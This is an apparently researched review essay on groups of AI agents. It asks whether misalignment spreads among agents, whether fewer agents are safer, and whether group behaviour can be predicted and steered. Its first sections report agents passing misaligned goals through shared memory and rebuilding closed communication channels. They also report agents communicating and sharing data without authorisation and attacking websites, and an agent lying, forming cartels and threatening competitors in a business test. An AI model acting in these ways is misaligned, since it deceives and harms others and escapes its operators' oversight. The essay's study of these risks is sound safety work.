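Companies usually check whether a model is aligned before they deploy it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is not enough, because a model that starts out benign could develop dangerous motives during deployment, and those motives could spread. The post describes this as the most plausible way for models to become consistently hostile in the near future.

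Anderson describes two ways many agents could go wrong together. Agents could pass bad ideas to one another, or all read the same harmful material in a shared environment, such as a company's code. Because copies of one model tend to fail together, he recommends monitors that run on a different model, ideally one from another family.

Some evidence suggests that bad behaviour can spread through ordinary interaction. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports on repeated three-player games in which an agent could gain by exploiting the others. Agents without special training or instructions became more antisocial as they played. Repeating their standing instructions often made this worse. Reinforcing the model's existing traits worked better.

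Anderson reports that *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that pass from agent to agent, found the risk of harmful spread easy to reduce with current methods. This is the strongest evidence against assuming that every group of agents is prone to it. But Anderson suggests that researchers may struggle to invent ideas as contagious as those that would arise in a real group. The result could partly reflect both effective methods and test ideas that were not contagious enough.

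*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), a more recent experiment, found misbehaviour that was much harder to remove. Its agents leave notes in a memory that later agents inherit. Every frontier model tested could pass on a misaligned goal this way. Even agents with misaligned values but no explicit goal, and no instruction to spread those values, did so in 18 percent of runs. The goals survived 100 unrelated sessions and carried over to more capable and better-aligned models.

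When a Claude Opus model checked the memory, the rate of spread fell from 71 to 34 percent. Removing the memory cut the rate to 11 percent, but not to zero, because agents stored the material in files instead. Similarly, OpenAI's agents built a new message board after losing their first. When an operator closes one channel, some agents will probably find another.

These results contradict *Mind Viruses* less directly than they seem to, because an agent's own notes are a different channel from messages between peers. An agent may have more reason to trust what looks like its own record than a message from another agent. The memory experiments also began with agents that were already misaligned, so they show that misalignment can last, which matters for anyone trying to clean up a system, but provide little evidence about how often it would arise.

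Anderson also argues that groups that form without permission will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members. An agent with a large goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others, and the groups that survive attempts to remove them will be the persistent ones. The argument is plausible but speculative. Anderson himself says the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed, since that group's goals never went much beyond passing its tests.

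### Training for teamwork can create new faults

Training agents to work in groups may be part of the problem as well as a remedy. OpenAI believes that its agents' unauthorised communication began as a side effect of such training. In some training tasks, agents could delegate work and talk to one another. In others they had no tools for this but occasionally found a way. An agent would leave itself a note in some shared place, another would find it, and both would realise that they could communicate. Severe cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

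Training can also make agents too obedient to one another. A subagent learns to carry out tasks that an orchestrator sends it, but it may not learn to check whether the sender has the authority to assign them. According to Anderson, OpenAI thinks this kind of training is an important reason its agents defer to others. An agent that readily drops its own task for one set by the group is useful as a subagent, but an unauthorised group can also recruit it easily.

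In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run rival businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened competitors and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the model resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson worries that agents trained to resist manipulation may hold on to their current goals and become harder for their operators to correct.

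Developers might instead reward each agent for its contribution to a shared result. Anderson expects this to encourage agents to exaggerate what they did, or to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Adding another model to punish such behaviour might not help, because agents would have a reason to deceive more subtly if undetected deceit still earned a high reward.

In response to the incident, OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original permissions. It also plans to reward them for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping. This seems better than just training agents to defer less, because agents with incompatible orders need to listen to one another, while agents on an illicit message board need to leave it. An agent has to know who is entitled to give it orders to do both.

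That is difficult when legitimate and illegitimate orders look alike. After one agent on the message board accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had sent a message. At least one agent then acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would have shown only who sent the message, and the sender had no more authority than the recipient.

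Tests of single agents will miss many of these faults, but Anderson finds very little testing of groups in the reports that companies publish with new models, apart from Vending Bench Arena and some basic tests for Opus 5. Even a thorough testing programme would cover only the groups that a company had thought to test, so it would miss cases like OpenAI's, where the company believed it was testing its agents separately.

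## The case for using fewer agents

If nobody can test every group that might form, operators could run smaller groups or a single agent. People can follow what a few agents do, and an agent that does all the work itself never has to pass anything to another agent.

### How many agents a person can follow

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. He co-wrote a book on agents and doesn't object to agents themselves, but he thinks they behave well only if a person watches them, and that a person can watch "perhaps fewer than ten". Besides the attack on Hugging Face, he lists attacks by OpenAI's agents on the code-sharing site RubyGems and on Australian government websites.

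In support, Davenport cites a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities govern shared resources. The paper treats ease of monitoring as the most important condition for success. The researchers want agents to monitor one another but admit that nobody has worked out how. Davenport concludes that people will have to do the monitoring, so there must be few enough agents for people to watch.

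He offers no evidence for the figure of ten, and it may be too high. The AI Village has had between 4 and 27 agents, and its staff miss a great deal of what the agents do. The number of agents is also only a rough guide to how much there is to read, since one agent working overnight can produce more than a person can check the next day.

### What a handoff loses

A separate reason to prefer one agent, raised by engineers in 2025, is that subagents working in parallel can make conflicting choices. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines an orchestrator that splits the job of copying the game Flappy Bird between two subagents. One builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other builds a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a third agent has to combine them. Giving both subagents the original request would not be enough, because its meaning may depend on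 earlier conversation. Even if they see the full history, they can't see each other's choices while they work, so the bird and the background may end up in different styles. Yan, who works at Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, recommends a single agent that does everything in order. If its history grows too long, another model can summarise it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the argument mathematically. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that a group writes from C. Then

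I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has C could always write the messages itself and then do whatever the group would have done with them, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M. In the bus report, C is the city's web page and M is the researcher's notes. However carefully the writer and the checker work, they can't recover a figure that the notes leave out.

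The theorem compares the best possible uses of C and M, but real models overlook things in long contexts. Agents that each read a short part may therefore do better than one agent that reads everything, as Anchan and Sen found with their bookkeeping task. The theorem also assumes that one agent could hold all the information, which is false if the job involves reading more pages than fit in its context.

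Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of multi-agent group on factual questions that require several steps, using Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models. The single agent and each group had the same number of tokens for reasoning. The single agent scored best, or statistically tied for best, at every token budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. The models are older and the questions are short, so the result may not apply to work that takes days.

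### Making a fair comparison

A group uses more computing than one agent answering once, so beating that agent proves little. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes comparing a group with the best single agent that uses the same total amount of computing.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies to see whether groups of agents still beat a single model when that model can also answer several times. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average. A majority vote on five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7 percent of the time, but after the agents debated, accuracy was only 71.5 percent. The gain came from asking five times, and the debate reduced it. Across the nine studies, groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also had a repeated-answer version. In 53 of these, the advantage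 disappeared or reversed when the single model could answer several times.

Even five answers may be too few for a fair comparison. When K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest messages, the tokens they use would pay for

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the share of each answer's tokens that the model writes, as opposed to reads. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, that is 20 answers.

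A simple model in the same paper shows how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, discussion lowers that share whenever

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose a, the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer in a round of discussion, is 20 percent, and b, the share of right agents that switch to a wrong one, is 10 percent. Discussion then raises accuracy only if it starts below 67 percent. Agents that start at 50 percent accuracy rise to 55 after one round, while agents that start at 80 percent fall to 76. The model leaves out that real agents presumably change their minds more readily when more of their peers disagree. Still, it gives a reason to expect discussion to help weak agents more than strong ones.

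Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that agents with identical evidence can't gain information by talking to each other, although talking may help them reason about that evidence. Agents with different evidence can gain information if they share it, but groups in the hidden-profile tests often failed to do so.

### When a group does better

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They matched the computing available to single agents and groups. On average, groups did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but the difference varied hugely between tasks.

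Using a group instead of a single agent helped most in financial analysis, where success rose from 34.9 percent for one agent to 63.1 percent for a group with an orchestrator. One subagent could study news and regulation, another could study company filings, and a third could study the effect on operations. Groups did the most harm in planning how to craft items in Minecraft, where a single agent succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and groups succeeded between 17.0 and 34.6 percent of the time. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the wall in three turns. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

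The way in which a group was organised affected how far its errors spread:

| Organisation | Tasks solved (%) | Error amplification | Coordination failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6 | 1.0 | None possible |
| Agents working separately | 37.0 | 17.2 | 0 |
| Peers that debate | 47.7 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 46.3 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Orchestrator, with subagents that also talk | 45.2 | 5.1 | 12.4 |

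The amplification figures estimate the extra work that errors cause during a run, not the number of failed tasks. Only the agents working separately solved far fewer tasks than a single agent, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. An orchestrator was best at preventing agents from forgetting facts the group had established. Adding conversation between subagents produced far more misunderstandings and conflicts.

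As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues also suggest adding agents only if a single agent solves less than about 45 percent of the tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best group would beat a single agent in 15 of 16 cases. However, each case had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The statistical term behind the 45 percent figure is also no longer significant after correcting for similarities within each set of tasks.

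Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared a single agent with a group made up of an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. The group did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business, and tied in the other. In the two combinations where the single agent scored clearly below 45 percent, the rule predicted that the group would do better, but it scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without a budget limit, the group at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's usual number of tokens.

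Yang and Shi's results are good evidence against this particular group but only weak evidence against groups in general, because this one had a design fault. The orchestrator could not see the definitions of the tools it was ordering the database agent to use, and only a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. In a small trial, showing it the definitions raised that to 72 percent, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change.

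Groups of agents do better than single agents at searching the web. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent as a single agent and 93.3 percent as a group, and Opus 4.8 scored 84.3 and 88.5, according to Anthropic's results in R&D World (2026). Using a group cut Mythos 5's failures by more than two-fifths. Some of the improvement probably comes from extra computing. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the gain from its Research feature to additional tokens.

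### One writer and several advisers

Software is a harder test because the pieces have to fit together. The main task in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agents could run but not read. Teams running on GPT-5.6 Sol did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Most also took longer, partly because the lead agent often sat idle while its workers ran.

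The workers were most useful for exploring the program before anyone wrote code. A lead that delegated only this planning, then wrote and checked the code itself, did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost. Adding planners kept improving the result, but beyond four workers, extra programmers and checkers added little. The programmers split the code into more files, which the lead had to fit together. Cheap models were useful as planners, but using them as programmers made the result worse than a single strong agent's. On a different set of tasks, where the agents received the program's layout in advance, delegating the programming worked best, so the advantage of delegating the planning depends on how much the agents have to discover.

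Yan reached a similar conclusion from experience. In *Multi-Agents* (2026), written ten months after his warning against groups, he reports that extra agents now help if only one agent writes. Cognition has an agent review Devin's proposed code changes, and it finds an average of two bugs per change, 58 percent of them severe. The reviewer does best when it hasn't seen the writer's context. Yan attributes this to long histories distracting models, and to a reviewer being freer to question instructions it never saw. This favours two agents over one, even when both run on the same model. But we can't tell from the number of bugs found how many both agents missed.

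Yan still calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction". *Avalon-M1* reports that Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool also warns of diminishing returns beyond a handful of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that groups of about eight agents use the fewest tokens per agent when building web applications. This is weak support for a limit of eight, because the number of tokens per agent doesn't measure the quality of the application.

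### Anthropic's trials with larger groups

Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 software projects appears to show a large advantage for coordination. In that search, 45 Mythos Preview agents that could talk to each other and choose where to look found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million tokens. Separate agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

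However, roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code, where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the core code, the group found about five flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' three. Some of the overall gain therefore came from being free to choose where to look, and an operator could give that freedom to agents that never communicate. But the group also built its own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, so coordination may have helped too. The group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so an operator who wants to find as many as possible should use both methods.

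In this search, an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the other agents' work. The fantasy-game trial was harder because the agents had to build on one another's code, and large groups running on older models abandoned much of what they wrote. The games had confusing controls and ran too fast for people to follow, however the researchers organised the groups. The trial is good evidence that 80 agents can waste a great deal of work, but it had no single agent for comparison, so it doesn't show whether one would have made a better game.

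### Would a limit on numbers reduce the risk?

A ban on large groups would limit how much work agents could do in a short time. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours could have put in up to 880,000 hours in total, which would take one agent a century. Yan points out that the best-known feats of large groups, such as Carlini's compiler, had goals that were simple to check. A mathematical proof is also simple to check. This suggests limiting large groups to such tasks, which would be a narrower rule than Davenport's. But agents can still do harm while working on tasks that are easy to check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on tasks that a program could score.

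A ban would also have to define "swarm". If the law counted only agents that work together, it might not have covered OpenAI's test, because the company believed its agents were working separately. If the law counted every agent a company runs at once, it would cover an ordinary service that gives each of 10,000 customers their own assistant.

Those assistants could still meet other companies' agents. If ten thousand owners ran one agent each, they would all comply with a limit of ten agents each, but their agents could still form a crowd on a site such as Moltbook. Anthropic expects that contact between agents could eventually exceed contact between people. A firm can reduce the risk from its own agents by running fewer of them, but it can't control how many other agents they meet.

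Small groups can also do harm. Three agents with conflicting instructions were enough for sabotage in Anthropic's trials, and groups of three to eight sellers fixed prices. A single agent with access to a company's payments could do more damage than a thousand that can only read public web pages. But single agents served competing users better than teams did in MAMUBench, and a single Opus 4.1 agent gave more ethical business advice than a group. Using fewer agents can therefore make a particular system safer, though the number of agents is a poor basis for comparing different systems.

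An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that Congress should regulate what agents may do in the real world. Two bills introduced in September 2026 take other approaches. The Ban ASI Act targets capability and, according to Forkast, would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. The Stop Rogue AI Act would require federal security standards that include inventories of agents and logs that nobody can secretly alter. Forkast reports that these standards would be mandatory for federal contractors and voluntary for other private companies. Good logs would probably have helped OpenAI more than a limit on the number of agents, because the staff running the test knew how many agents they had launched but not that more than a thousand of them were talking to one another.

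## Can a group be predicted from its members, and does it respond smoothly?

A company that keeps a large group of agents still has to find out how to influence it. With probabilistic steering, measuring how one change shifts the odds of an outcome can take hundreds of runs, which is impractical for a very large group. Operators could avoid most of these runs if they could predict the group's behavior from tests of single agents, because testing one agent takes much less computation. It would also help if groups responded smoothly, since the effect of a small change would then show roughly what a larger one would do. If a group instead barely responds until a change reaches some threshold and then shifts abruptly, a cautious trial just below that threshold may find almost no effect.

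### An example with a tipping point

Suppose 1,000 agents write dates in an old format, and their operator wants them to use a new one. In each round, every agent looks at three others picked at random and uses the format that most of them used last. If a share x of the agents uses the new format, the chance that at least two of the three do is

3x² − 2x³

A mean-field model predicts a population from the average influence on each member. Here it assumes every agent faces the same odds, so each agent's chance of using the new format is also the share of agents that use it in the next round. A starting share of 60 percent rises to 65, 72 and 80 percent and soon reaches 100, while a starting share of 40 percent falls to 35, 28 and 20 percent and soon reaches zero. The two end states are attractors, states that the population settles into and tends to stay in. The starting points that lead to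 an attractor form its basin, and the two basins meet at 50 percent.

Now suppose that everyone uses the old format, and the operator instructs a share c of the agents to use the new one whatever the others do. The next round's share becomes

c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

| Agents told to use the new format | Agents that end up using it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 60 |
| 100 | 167 |
| 110 | 224 |
| 120 | 1,000 |

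The tipping point is one ninth of the population, or about 111 agents. An operator who tried 50 and 100 agents would probably conclude that the method had a modest effect. An operator who tried 120 could still miss the jump by stopping early, because only about 30 percent of the population has switched after 15 rounds, while nearly all of it has after 30.

### Forecasting how far a post spreads

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used tests of single agents to forecast how far a political post would spread in networks of 1,000 agents. The agents ran on a small, open 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. A few agents shared the post at the start. Each time another of an agent's contacts shared it, the program prompted the agent to decide whether to share it too. The prompt contained only a short instruction to maximise engagement,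 the text of the post, and the statement that m of the agent's k contacts supported it. The agent had no memory of earlier decisions.

The researchers asked the model the question 200 times for each combination of m and k, and f(m, k) is the proportion of yes answers. They covered nearly every number of contacts up to 155, which took about two million queries for each of four posts. Two posts were about migration, one was about defunding the police and one was about gun rights.

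An agent with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent that hasn't yet shared a message has a 10 percent chance of doing so when its first contact shares it, 20 percent when a second does and 40 percent when a third does. The chance that it will have shared after all three is 57 percent. A mean-field calculation combines these probabilities with how many contacts agents have. It starts with the first sharers, works out how many agents would follow, and repeats the step until the number stops rising.

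These forecasts closely matched simulations in which every agent queried the model, including the tipping point at which a post spread to most of the network. On a network with a few very well-connected agents, a post reached half the population once 5.6 to 14.7 percent of agents, depending on the post, had shared it at the start. The police post and one of the migration posts spread slightly more easily than forecast.

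The number of contacts an agent had strongly affected whether it shared a post. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it (at most 1 percent of the time), while one that saw 20 of its 100 contacts share it did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. Both agents saw the same proportion of contacts share the post, so a forecast based on proportions gives them the same probability of sharing it. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over all numbers of contacts, the forecasts for the network with very well-connected agents were off by an average of 17 to 38 percent of the population.

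The error from averaging changed direction, so no simple correction would fix it. Averaging usually overestimated how easily posts spread. But on a sparse network, the gun post spread from 1.6 percent of agents to about 73 percent, and the averaged forecast missed this completely. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared that post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time, compared with at most 23 percent for the other posts.

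Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the full forecast was expected to succeed, because an agent without memory that receives the same prompt in a test and in a group will behave the same way in both. Listing everything an agent responds to is harder. An agent in the AI Village reads its own notes, a chat and screenshots, and nobody could ask it 200 questions for every combination of these. The researchers suggest adding details such as personas and memory one at a time until the forecast matches the group. This is a sensible plan, but they tested only one small model with one prompt, so it's unclear how many details the forecast would need for a realistic agent.

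### Group size can change the outcome

A group of agents with memory can still be predicted if each agent remembers little. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents that remember their last five meetings. In each meeting, two agents drawn at random each name one of two words, such as "he" and "she". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers could record how likely a model was to say each word given each memory. After checking that this table closely reproduced the results from smaller groups of real agents, they used it to simulate large populations without calling the model again. They did this for 11 pairs of words and four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

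GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "African" and "White", but groups agreed on "African" more often as they grew, in 60 percent of runs with 3 agents, 72 percent with 10, 98 percent with 100, and practically always with 1,000. Interaction could even reverse a preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually agreed on "gay".

Large groups were the most predictable because chance affects them less, but their behavior could not be reliably predicted from small groups. More than a quarter of the ten-agent groups agreed on "White", while groups of 1,000 almost never did. The result became certain at sizes ranging from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An operator who tests ten agents before launching ten thousand may therefore see outcomes that will never occur at full size.

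Flint and colleagues' mean-field theory explains most of these results. For most pairs of words, either only one agreement is stable, or both are and the population's starting state leads to one of them. The theory also explains why large Llama populations never agreed on "less" or "more", since neither agreement is stable. The group can therefore be predicted from an agent's responses to every possible memory, but not from its first choice alone.

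Which agents meet can also change the outcome. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks. A population of 100,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but always settled on "he" when each agent had only four fixed contacts. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always led to agreement, however, the same word won most runs on every network.

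### Better prediction of agents, worse forecasts of groups

Agents that exchange arguments are harder to capture in a table. *Physics of Agents* (2026) adapts a physics model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. In the adapted version, each agent changes its opinion to reduce social pressure from the agents it is connected to. The model predicted group behaviour on questions not used to fit it and on new kinds of network.

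In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) asked whether predicting each agent better also means predicting the group better. Itkin fitted simpler statistical models to 9,455 published runs of 32 agents from the same project. Each model predicted an agent's next opinion from facts such as its current opinion and the group's average. Itkin then let the models generate whole runs by themselves and compared the average opinion in those runs with that of the real agents.

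Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual agents in all 16 combinations of language model, question type and test. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, but when the network was also new, the improvement was too uncertain to count as a gain. Adding past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 combinations but did not clearly improve group forecasts.

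In one case, which Itkin picked because the reversal was so clear, individual predictions improved while the error in the group's average opinion rose from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 (everyone disagrees) to 1 (everyone agrees). A model that left out all interaction had an error of only 0.17. This can happen because a model that generates a whole run works from its own earlier predictions. A slight bias toward predicting agreement makes the next round's input more favourable to agreement, which leads the model to predict even more of it.

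Some of Itkin's earlier findings disappeared in a further test with 24 new statements. One was that using past opinions made forecasts worse for Gemma agents but better for Qwen agents. Given three rounds of data, the best forecast for Qwen agents came from a model with two numbers: the chance that an agent will agree in the next round if it agrees now, and the chance that it will agree if it disagrees now. A network model fitted to the same three rounds had about ten times the squared error.

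These results differ from Baumann and Starnini's mainly because of the setting. In their study, agents saw one count and could only share or not share, so the measurements left nothing out. Itkin's agents had personas and wrote messages, but the statistical models used mostly yes-or-no opinions. Itkin recommends checking a forecast against whole runs of the group and comparing it with a very simple baseline, which is the more relevant advice for an operator.

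Chance can make even a well-founded forecast wrong. Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against one another for 40 rounds. Betting theory predicts that the best-informed agent will end up with nearly all the money. When three agents saw the same fact through sensors of different quality, the one with the perfect sensor finished with at least 99.9 percent of the money in all five markets. Theory also predicts that two agents with identical information will finish equal, but they did in only two of the four markets that could be scored. The agents staked everything they had, so an agent was ruined for good if it lost a single bet that the other hadn't made.

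### A population that moved all at once

Qian also ran the most direct test of whether a group of current agents responds smoothly. Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The operator wanted them at position 0 and gave a bonus γ to agents that chose it. A competing reward rose by g with each step away from 0, to a peak of 12g at position 12. Agents also received a small reward for being at the same position as their neighbours. Qian tested three values of γ with three values of g and ran each combination eight times, for a total of 72 runs.

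The theory under test is a mean-field model in which the population's average distance from the target is proportional to

V × g / γ

where V measures how spread out the agents are. With the same spread, doubling the bonus should halve the distance. The table shows the average distance that Qian found. The top row gives the competing reward at its peak.

| Bonus for position 0 | Peak reward 3 | Peak reward 8.4 | Peak reward 24 |
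|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 10.6 |

When the bonus exceeded the peak reward, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round of all eight runs, but when it was smaller, most runs ended at or near the peak. The agents did not stay spread out enough in any run for the theory to apply, so Qian considers the result a failure to find conditions for testing the theory rather than a refutation of it.

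Near the boundary, chance determined the outcome. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven runs ended between positions 10 and 15, and one ended almost exactly at the target. The average of 10.6 is misleading because it suggests that the population moved a little towards the target, which didn't happen in any run.

The evidence does not fully support Qian's conclusion that interventions on such groups either switch the population from one attractor to another or do nothing. The agents could read the payouts in their prompts, and the best-paid position changes from 12 to 0 exactly when γ exceeds 12g. A single sensible agent would switch at the same point, so most of the jump may not be a group effect. The run that settled at the target despite the lower pay is better evidence of a group effect, since the agents may have stayed there partly to remain with their neighbours.

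Another of Qian's comparisons, presented as exploratory, appears to favour removing temptations over adding rewards for good behaviour, but the two changes weren't equal in size. At the same boundary setting, lowering g by 0.5 moved the agents to the target in all eight runs, while raising γ by 0.5 didn't help. Lowering g by 0.5 cuts the peak reward by 6, so it changed what the agents could earn by 12 times as much as raising γ did.

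These results also don't contradict the mean-field forecasts that worked. Baumann and Starnini's model and Flint and colleagues' model both allow a population to change abruptly, as the model of the date formats does. Qian's result counts against the simpler assumption that doubling the effort doubles the effect.

### Jumps within runs and changes in the odds

Probabilistic steering can work even if every run ends at one extreme or the other. For example, a larger bonus might raise the share of runs that reach the target from one in eight to three in eight. Qian's experiment can't show whether this happens, because it tested only three widely spaced bonus values, with eight runs of each combination.

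The size of the group probably determines how much chance can affect the outcome. Suppose 40 percent of the agents in the date example start with the new format. The share should fall to about 35 percent in the next round. With 20 agents, chance alone raises it to half or more in about one group in eight, and such a group may go on to adopt the new format. With 1,000 agents, this practically never happens. Raising the starting share from 40 to 45 percent would noticeably improve the new format's odds in the small group but not in the large one.

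Flint and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since the proportion of groups agreeing on one word rose from 60 percent with 3 agents to nearly 100 percent with 1,000. If this holds for real work, the odds of an outcome will be easiest to adjust in small groups. With large groups, an operator would do better to look for the tipping point and keep the group well to the desired side of it. The jump can then help, because a population in a good attractor will tend to stay there without much supervision.

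### How many committed agents it takes

A committed minority is a set of agents that always promote one convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) that such a minority can overturn a convention that a population of language-model agents has already adopted. Passaro and colleagues report that the share needed in that work ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model. In experiments with groups of people, it was 25 percent.

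Passaro and colleagues measured how much the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on where those agents are in the network. They simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which half the agents had four or five contacts and a few had up to 100. For each case, they looked for the smallest share that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs. The median was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions. The best-connected placement required the fewest committed agents, or tied for the fewest, in every case.

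The results also varied with the convention. When any two agents could meet, a median of 17 percent of GPT-4o agents had to be committed to the other word to displace the one the population preferred. For QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba, the median was 44 percent. Llama agents would abandon a word they did not prefer when only about 0.2 percent were committed to the other. In seven cases, the entire population had to be committed.

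An operator therefore can't rely on a general tipping point such as 25 percent, but may be able to calculate the one for their own system. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a human population can predict its tipping point. This should be easier with agents, because researchers can question them as often as they like. However, an attacker could do the same calculation, and would then need only a few ordinary-looking agents in the right places to tip the group.

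*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. Committed agents stopped the others from agreeing but didn't win them over. Groups running on one Llama model agreed in every run without committed agents and in none with them. With two other models, consensus also became less common, but the average opinion moved by only about 0.03. The paper concludes that the choice of network "hardly matters" to the outcome.

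Part of this disagreement comes from the task. Passaro and colleagues' agents had to choose one of two words and gained by matching, so a population could move from one agreement to the other. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, agents could apparently hold positions in between, and a stubborn minority could leave them there. This could explain why committed agents won in one study and only blocked agreement in the other. The difference in tasks doesn't justify a general claim that networks hardly matter, because Passaro and colleagues and Baumann and Starnini found large network effects. Running both tasks with the same models on the same networks would show how much of the disagreement is due to the task.

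The studies also differ on whether discussion leads agents towards the truth. *Physics of Agents* found that agents with the right answer to a factual question influenced others more than agents with a wrong one, so groups became more accurate. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, groups running on four of the eight models reliably came to agree on false claims, and changing the connections between agents didn't prevent this. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so both findings could be correct. Before encouraging more discussion, an operator needs to know whether it moves their group towards right or wrong answers.

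### Gradual control of single agents

If a group tends to jump, an operator would like finer control over its members. One option is activation steering, which changes a model's activations directly. If h is the model's activation at some layer and w is a direction associated with a trait, such as a taste for risk, the model continues from

h + λw

The operator can set λ to any value, whereas the wording of a prompt has no such dial.

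Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared prompting with steering on an older Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Agents chose between a guaranteed 50 tokens and a 50% chance of winning n tokens. Without intervention, they switched to gambling when n reached about 125. A prompt that described the agent as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made agents gamble for as little as 20 to 25 tokens. Amplifying the model's risk-related features lowered the switching point to about 75 tokens, and amplifying them more lowered it to between 65 and 70. With a direction learned from examples of risky and safe choices, the researchers could set the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2.

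Prompting sometimes changed behavior gradually. The same researchers tested an ultimatum game, in which an agent accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens and both players get nothing if the agent rejects it. The lowest offer that agents accepted ranged from about 10 to 40 tokens, depending on how many of the worked examples in the prompt ended in acceptance. On a task that involved listing uses for a brick, asking the model to reason first improved its creativity score, while amplifying features related to creativity did not. Activation steering therefore offers finer control over only some traits, which an operator would have to identify by testing, and it requires access to the model's internals.

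Fan and colleagues tested agents only one at a time, and gradual control of members doesn't guarantee gradual control of the group. In the date example, each agent's chance of using the new format rises smoothly with the number of others that use it, yet the population still switches abruptly. Conversely, if agents ignore one another and each switches abruptly at a different bonus, the share that has switched rises gradually as the bonus grows. Copies of one model will tend to switch at the same bonus, so a mixture of models might respond more smoothly than a group of copies, but none of these studies tested this.

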